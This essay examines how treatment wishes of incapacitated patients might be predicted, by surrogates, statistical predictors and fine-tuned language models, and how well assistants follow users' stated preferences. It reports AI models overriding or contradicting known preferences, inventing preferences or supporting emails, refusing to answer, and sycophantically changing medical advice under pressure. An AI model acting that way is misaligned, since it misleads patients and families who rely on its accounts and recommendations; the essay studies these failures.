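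*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with a crude rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. The scenarios were easier than average, and the researchers had to decide how the rule applied to vague prognoses such as "unlikely". Still, surrogates who knew the patient well did no better than a generic rule.

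In one of those surveys, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule gives that answer for everybody, so it is wrong for anyone who would want to be kept alive. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting data on who those people are.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey a large population about their background, health, attitudes and what they would choose in hypothetical cases. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given characteristics would most likely choose.

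### A hundred patients

Suppose 100 patients face the same decision, and 80 of them would want treatment. The table compares treating everyone, relying on surrogates who are right 68% of the time, and relying on an imaginary personal predictor that is right 75% of the time. Each accuracy rate applies equally to patients who would want treatment and those who wouldn't.

| Method | Right for the 80 who want treatment | Right for the 20 who don't | Total right |
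|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Surrogates | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Personal predictor | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Treating everyone is the most accurate method overall, but it is wrong for the entire minority of 20 patients who would refuse treatment. The surrogates make more mistakes, including withholding treatment from about 26 people who wanted it. If letting someone die against their wishes is worse than treating them against their wishes, that is a further reason to treat everyone. A predictor that used age or religion would be right about some of the patients who would refuse, but not those whose wishes are unusual for their group.

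Personal evidence works best when combined with the population figure. Suppose that 12 of the 20 patients who would refuse treatment once wrote an email saying so, and that four of the 80 who want it wrote something similar, perhaps after a bad day at a hospital. Of the 16 patients with such an email, 12 would refuse, so it makes sense to follow the email. If doctors withhold treatment from those 16 and treat everyone else, they make the right choice for 88 patients, including 12 of the 20 who would refuse. They then rely on the majority's preference only for patients who left no evidence of their own.

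### Training a model on one patient

Earp and colleagues propose getting that evidence by fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient. This could include emails, medical records, social media posts, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and choices in experiments that trade one value against another. Relatives could add what they know. In one version, the developers would start with a model already trained on population data, combining the two kinds of evidence much as in the example. The model would predict the treatment the patient wanted, how she wanted others to decide for her, and how strongly she felt about each.

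To argue that this could work, Earp and colleagues cited evidence from other tasks, such as predicting movie ratings. They also cited the model of Daniel Dennett, which they said gave answers convincingly similar to his. The model did sound like him, but it misreported some of his central views. Earp and colleagues conceded that such studies concerned style and argument rather than medical choices.

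The critics Starke and Jox worried that the model would fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed the model, treat this as a technical problem in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), since developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They want someone to build the system and test whether the problem occurs.

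The worry seems more serious than that reply suggests. In the experiment on metaphors, a model did not learn an implausible comparison when it appeared once in the fine-tuning data, only when it was repeated several times. Many patients will have mentioned feeding tubes once, if ever. Training longer on medical material, as Earp and colleagues suggest, might help. But a search of a patient's records could find that one sentence without any fine-tuning, and her family could read it.

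### What the first tests found

Starke and Jox helped build the first working predictor, using other kinds of machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models based on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on aging. One used demographics, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were better than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), reaching up to 70.6% accuracy.

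The demographic model also beat the partners, so the result doesn't show that personal information was necessary. As with the digital twins, the accuracy means little unless we know how common each answer is.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested GPT-4o with 15 people. Each participant told the model what they valued and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want CPR in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. After each choice, they saw the model's recommendation and could give it feedback for the next round.

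The main result is that participants agreed with the model in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, the model had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted its recommendation. The model matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Based on the published choices, giving everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. This comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage because it didn't have the group's answers, but there is still little evidence that it had learned much about individuals.

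In those nine cases, participants may have found the model's reasons helpful, but they may also have deferred to it. Agreement after the fact is therefore a poor measure of whether a system has correctly identified what someone wants.

A few examples of someone's choices may not help a prompted model much either. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models saw 20 of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys and had to predict others. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of the person's choices, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients derived from real patients' answers. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between two treatments, compared with 50% for guessing,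 and the benefit of more examples leveled off.

Both kinds of predictor could also be less accurate for minorities. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often underdocument marginalized patients' preferences. It notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model that learned this pattern could easily stereotype a Black patient who doesn't want resuscitation as wanting it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but surrogates also worried about bias against minorities and about hospitals using predictions to deny expensive care.

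### Objections to predicting what a patient wants

Suppose a demographic predictor correctly predicts that S would refuse the feeding. Some philosophers think that acting on this prediction would still fail to respect her autonomy, because it is based on what similar women want and not on anything she valued. In *Messy autonomy*, John (2018) finds it ethically troubling to rely on such predictions in life-or-death cases. On the strongest version of this view, decisions about S should use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself.

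A model trained on S's own words largely avoids that complaint. Critics reply that a machine still can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody would object if her husband correctly remembered what she wanted without knowing why. Their answer is convincing when the model repeats a wish she expressed, but less convincing when it infers a wish from her shopping history, because she never made the decision the model attributes to her.

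Mainz (2022) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that people may also care about how others work out their wishes. Someone might hate the idea of an algorithm reading their messages, for example. Earp and colleagues would let people opt out or exclude particular sources, which protects those who are asked in time. S wasn't asked in time, and Earp and colleagues take no position on whether to go ahead without consent in such cases.

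Past wishes can also differ from present ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. A model trained on decades of writing could blend an old view with a newer one, as happened with Dennett. Advance directives and relatives' memories also go out of date, and a model could at least draw on messages the patient wrote last month. The decision is harder when a patient has lost the ability to decide but seems content with a life she once said she wouldn't want. Substituted judgment favors her earlier wishes, though Earp and colleagues allow that her current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right.

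The model could give reasons to help families judge its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a model citing an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. But fine-tuning doesn't give a model a file of emails to consult, so it could invent an email, or cite a real one that agrees with an answer it reached in another way. The family would need to see the email itself.

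Nobody can check the prediction by asking the patient, who may die or may recover with her mind changed by the experience. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that every method has the same problem, including asking relatives. They suggest comparing how well methods predict the hypothetical choices of people who can still answer, and studying patients shortly before they lose capacity. These tests can show which method is better, though hypothetical choices may differ from real ones.

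Other commentators have proposed a use that avoids several of these objections. The model would draft an advance directive while the person can still read it, and she would correct the mistakes. The document would then express her decision, and she could add any unusual wish the model had missed.

### An assistant that has been told

An ordinary assistant seems to have a much easier job, because the user is present and has said what they want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such preferences. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics, each paired with a later question. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose questions to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference, so a model couldn't score well by ignoring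 it.

They expressed each preference in three ways: as a direct statement, through the user's reactions to a list of options, or in passing during a longer conversation. They separated the preference from the question with up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats. Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the replies, and a manual check of 200 judgments found that 5% were wrong.

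With no reminder, accuracy on directly stated preferences fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns, and was below 10% for most models after ten. The reminder was a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference, without repeating it. The table shows results for three of the stronger models on restaurant recommendations.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
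|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In many of these failures, the model still had the preference but didn't use it. After ten turns, Gemini could find the preference when reminded that there was one. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, which looks like forgetting, but it restored o1-preview's performance almost completely. Multiple-choice results also suggest that models retain preferences they don't act on. In conversations about as long as the ten-turn ones, six models chose the option that fit the preference 42% to 74% of the time without a reminder, compared with 25% for guessing.

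For most models, retrieving the five most relevant exchanges and adding them to the prompt worked at least as well as a reminder. Asking a model to criticize and revise its own answer helped less. Fine-tuning a small Mistral model on 16 of the topics made it better at following preferences on the other four, and it kept following them in conversations much longer than those it was trained on. Surprisingly, models followed a preference better when the user had stated several, even conflicting ones, possibly because the additional preferences drew more attention to preferences in general.

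Reminders made the models ignore the preference less often, but also sometimes led them to acknowledge it and then contradict it, make up a different preference, or refuse to answer.

All the models in PrefEval date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how often current assistants lose track of a preference. Research on newer models suggests they can still give a known preference too little weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 medical cases followed directly by a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than its length. The models always acknowledged the statement, but their recommendations changed only modestly. A small change isn't always a mistake, since one treatment may be best for patients with different values. But the results show that an assistant's acknowledgment of a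 preference is poor evidence that it acted on it.

### Forgetting, overriding and refusing

Suppose a user says she won't take anything that makes her drowsy, and later asks what to take for back pain. An assistant that has forgotten this recommends a common but sedating drug. One that overrides her mentions her preference but recommends the same drug because most patients take it. Asking the assistant to repeat her preference would distinguish these failures, since only the second assistant could do it.

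Now suppose she asks for ibuprofen and has mentioned that she takes a blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding, so the assistant has a good reason not to recommend it, based on her situation rather than the typical patient's. It should explain the risk and offer other options that won't make her drowsy. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants, uses a similar standard. When a patient's preferred option is unavailable, the assistant should explain why and set out the alternatives, without silently substituting one or choosing for the patient.

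Developers' published rules mostly favor the individual over the typical user. In OpenAI's Model Spec, many guidelines are defaults that a user can override even without an explicit instruction, for example through what they said earlier. Instructions from the business that deploys the model still outrank the user's. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It may voice concerns about a user's choice but should generally respect it, and if it won't do all of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing it badly.

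Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall. This makes sense when answering some of those people could be dangerous. It would be a poor way to answer the woman with back pain, who has said what she wants and would bear the consequences herself.

Neither set of rules fully settles whose wishes count when a relative types on a patient's behalf, because the relative is the user but the patient receives the treatment. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models in conversations where either the patient or a caregiver favored a medically inferior option. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their answers in 45.3% of cases when the patient favored the inferior option, compared with 14.5% in neutral conversations. For caregivers, the figures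 were 44.7% and 15.2%. The models shouldn't have changed their medical judgment for either speaker. But a competent patient may choose the inferior treatment for herself, while a caregiver using substituted judgment may choose it only if the patient would have.
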